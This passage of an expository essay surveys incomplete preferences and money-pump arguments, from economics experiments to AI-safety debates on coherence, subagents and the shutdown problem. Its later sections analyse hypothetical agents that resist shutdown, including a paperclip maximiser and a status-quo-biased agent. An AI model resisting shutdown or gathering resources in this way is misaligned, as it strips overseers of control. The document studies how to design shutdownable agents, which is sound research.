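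But the test can miss gaps in preferences that depend on ownership. A minimum-gain collector who starts with nothing scores the painting and the violin equally, at $300, and chooses whichever one comes with an extra $10. Eliaz and Ok's test would classify this collector as indifferent between the two. Yet once the collector owns the violin, he refuses to trade it for the painting plus $10. The agents in Ortoleva's model and in Masatlioglu and Ok's also have complete preferences when they have no status quo. Their preferences are incomplete about when to give something up, and a person can have such preferences without being indecisive in Eliaz and Ok's sense.

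The test also requires more information than ordinary choices provide, because people usually take one option even when they would accept several. To address this, Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let laboratory participants select more than one option and used the data to separate strict preference, indifference and indecision. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) adapts Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary at random. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's preferences but contradict models with complete preferences. Their evidence supports the existence of incomplete preferences caused by multiple priors.

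## 2018 to 2026: can AI agents with incomplete preferences avoid money pumps?

People who study the risks of advanced AI became interested in preferential gaps for a different reason. Many of them expected capable AI systems to maximise expected utility, because they thought any other agent would be vulnerable to money pumps.

### The coherence argument

The *coherence argument* has two premises. First, an agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy. Second, sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently capable agents will act like expected utility maximisers. Writers on AI risk often add that such agents would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

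Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses circular preferences to argue that a sensible person's preferences need some consistent order. Someone whose preferences among cities run in a circle will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between them. The argument doesn't imply that a sensible person must prefer Berkeley to San Francisco. Yudkowsky presents this result as one of a large family of coherence theorems.

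Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the coherence argument doesn't show that an AI system will pursue goals in any interesting sense, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. A later objection concerned completeness. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences fit expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. The collector who can't rank the painting and the violin has incomplete preferences, though not circular ones. The coherence argument therefore needs a money pump that works against such preferences.

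### Wentworth's committees

In "Why Subagents?" (2019), John Wentworth described an agent that, between anchovy and mushroom pizza, prefers whichever it already has. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it by offering swaps. Wentworth had been looking for the utility function of financial markets. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he explains that even ideal markets, from which nobody can extract free money, do not maximise expected utility. A market's preferences depend on the path it has taken, which violates an assumption of the coherence theorems.

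Wentworth proposed treating such a system as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. Like a minimum-gain agent, the committee leaves its status quo only if every member agrees. Participants in the AI debate seem to have arrived at this idea without Sagi's paper. Thornley's later work cites both Bewley, and Masatlioglu and Ok, but the participants do not appear to have drawn the logical link to the no-regret condition.

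### Thornley's rule

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the results people cite for the first premise supports it. Exploitation does not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments, which show how inconsistent probabilities can lead to sure losses, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

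Thornley proposed a simple defence against money pumps, in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B then refuses to trade B for A−, because A− is worse than A. It has no preference between B and A−, so refusing does not go against its preferences.

The rule never forces an agent to choose something it likes less if its preferences are transitive and it knows what choices are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C, where B is worse than A. The rule requires C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A, so the agent would have given up A for a choice between two worse options. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

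The rule also blocks Gustafsson's four-step pump. Someone who has turned down B at the third step cannot take B− at the fourth, so going on is no longer risky and they don't have to take A− at the start. Gustafsson would object that options already passed up should not affect a rational choice. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do, and an agent can follow Thornley's rule even if philosophers consider it irrational.

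### The case for filling the gaps

Wentworth had meanwhile changed his position. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to more complete ones. In their example, they share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Wentworth values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1. Lorell values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

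Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If they refuse both offers, Wentworth averages 1.5 and Lorell 2. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, Wentworth's average rises to 2 and Lorell's to 2.5. They now act as if they had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

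If the pepperoni offer comes three times as often as the anchovy offer, the same contract lowers Lorell's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by making the contract random. If Lorell gives up the veto with probability one third, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no three options fit that pattern, a utility function already describes the agent's preferences.

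They present the argument as a sketch and note that the agents, oddly, ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent's preferences before it starts trading. The argument also assumes that both parties agree on how likely each offer is.

### Thornley's answer

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing between options with a preferential gap, the veto. Under Thornley's alternative, the *Caprice Rule*, an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something better, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the single-sweetening pump, trading for B and then A+ is better than keeping A, so the agent makes the first trade. It may then keep B or trade for A+, and a contract would not improve on either outcome.

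This requires the agent to know what offers are coming, and Wentworth objected that even an agent that thinks ahead may not know this. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If A+ has a 50% chance of becoming available after B, trading for B is a gamble between A+ and B. The agent may have no preference between that gamble and keeping A, so keeping A would not be a mistake.

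Another participant found this unconvincing, because trading for B can turn out better than keeping A and never turns out worse. But "never worse" includes cases where the outcomes are unranked, and Thornley showed that a general principle of this kind produces circular preferences. Let A−/B+ be a coin toss that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails, where plus and minus signs mark slightly better and worse versions of an outcome. The principle ranks A above A−/B+, because A is better on heads and unranked on tails. For similar reasons it ranks A−/B+ above B, B above A+/B−, and A+/B− above A.

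Thornley's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that agents will fill the gaps in their own preferences to escape money pumps. But a training process might still fill the gaps for them, and Thornley concedes that agents may have no reason to preserve their gaps either. If an agent that had no preference between A and B comes to prefer A, it will choose A where it might have chosen B, which is no loss by its earlier preferences.

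### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated plans in general. Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, an agent considers the plans that its preferences allow now and avoids any that was strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. The second step only narrows down plans that are already allowed, so the agent never acts against a preference. The results cover decisions with known outcomes and decisions that depend on chance, and they apply both to agents that make a new plan at every step and to agents that reason backwards from the end. Preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one.

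Another worry, which Petersen calls *trammelling*, is that an agent following this kind of rule could, after enough unexpected choices, end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent chooses B over A and later, unexpectedly, has to choose between B and A−. The rule makes it choose B, even though it has no preference between B and A−.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this worry rests on a confusion when the agent knows what choices might arise. A mule that can't compare hay and water picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. For choices the agent had not considered, Petersen proves that no gaps close unless new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually unranked options limits how many can close, and some remain open however many choices the agent makes.

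### Testing a minimum-gain agent

We can test the same pumps on a minimum-gain agent, which satisfies Sagi's condition. In this example, the agent has two valuations, which score A at (3, 1), A+ at (3.5, 1.5), A− at (2.5, 0.5) and B at (1, 3). The table shows the smaller of its two gains from each possible move.

| Status quo | A− | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| B | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |

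Like anyone who follows the inertia rule, this agent avoids the souring pump by refusing B. If it starts with B and turns down A, it will also refuse A−.

By the earlier result on chains of choices, an agent without regret never ends up preferring something it turned down to what it holds, provided it could always keep what it had. Thornley's rule requires the same thing, but an agent that follows it and has traded A for B must remember A to refuse A−, since its preferences between B and A− give it no reason to refuse. The minimum-gain agent needs to know only what it holds now, so it doesn't have to remember past offers.

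The drawback is that the agent never gets A+ in the sweetening pump, even with foresight. It can predict that once it held B it would refuse A+, which would score −1.5, so it expects the first trade to leave it with B. If the last offer beat B on both valuations, say (3.5, 3.5), an agent with foresight would make both trades. But it would still miss out on (1000, 2.9), which is slightly worse than B on the second valuation.

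The agent can get A+ if it keeps A as its reference point until the sequence is over. A then scores 0, B −2 and A+ 0.5, so it trades A for B and then B for A+. During the sequence, though, it ranks everything by a single fixed formula, the smaller of its two gains over A, and so acts like an ordinary maximiser with complete preferences. The gaps in its preferences reappear only when A+ becomes the reference point for the next sequence, so they would never reappear if it treated its whole life as one sequence.

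Thornley's and Petersen's rules avoid this dilemma by allowing moves between unranked options. In the sweetening pump, their agents can end up with either B or A+, so the gap remains within the sequence. But these agents have to remember the options they passed up and anticipate later choices. The minimum-gain agent doesn't need to do either, but it loses opportunities and has a reason to accept Wentworth and Lorell's contract. If its two valuations are Wentworth's and Lorell's, the first contract raises the average on each by 0.5. The agent would have to bind itself to the contract, because once it held mushroom it would want to refuse anchovy.

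### Why gaps matter for shutdown

The *shutdown problem* is to design AI agents that shut down on command, do not try to prevent or cause that command, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposed solving it by giving agents incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences is safe only if it finds a longer and a shorter run exactly equally good, and the slightest improvement to either makes it prefer that one. An agent with a preferential gap between the two runs can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

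*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of running on and making two more, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, the effort keeps it from making the first paperclip, but it has a 90% chance of running on and making two, for an average of 1.8. An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips therefore resists. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none in a short run and three instead of two in a long one, so it does not resist.

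Money pumps threaten this proposal if they give agents a reason to complete their preferences. Thornley's answer is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley's proposal only requires that agents be able to do it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents incur a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues had trained agents to collect coins in a small grid while varying the length of their runs at random. Thorstad points out that these agents are no more likely to extend their runs when the extra time would bring in far more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and it seems hard to avoid, since an agent that will not work to prolong its run must give up whatever a longer run would have brought. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is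 necessary, because a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take it into account.

An agent that favors its status quo is not a substitute for Thornley's, because the same preferences can lead it to resist shutdown or comply, depending on what counts as the status quo. Suppose a minimum-gain agent gives staying on the scores (3, 1) and shutting down (1, 3), and its status quo is to stay on. Shutdown then scores −2, so the agent will resist whenever resisting lowers its score by less than 2 on each valuation. If the shutdown command changes its status quo to being off, the agent complies, because resistance now scores below −2. Thornley's agents have no such default, because Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random.

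In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the human's preferences as incomplete, rather than the AI agent's. If people must choose between two answers they can't compare, their choices will vary and look like mistakes. A robot that is certain about what they want will then never defer to them. The problem disappears if people can report that two options are incomparable and follow Bewley's inertia rule, keeping the default unless a proposal is better on every valuation.

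To handle shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues make the human's command part of the status quo, but they don't rely on the robot's attachment to the status quo. They first consider a bonus for obedience that outweighs anything the robot could gain from its task. No finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks, and with an infinite one the robot couldn't tell a good way of obeying from a bad one. They therefore give the command strict priority, so the robot considers task performance only when choosing among actions that obey.
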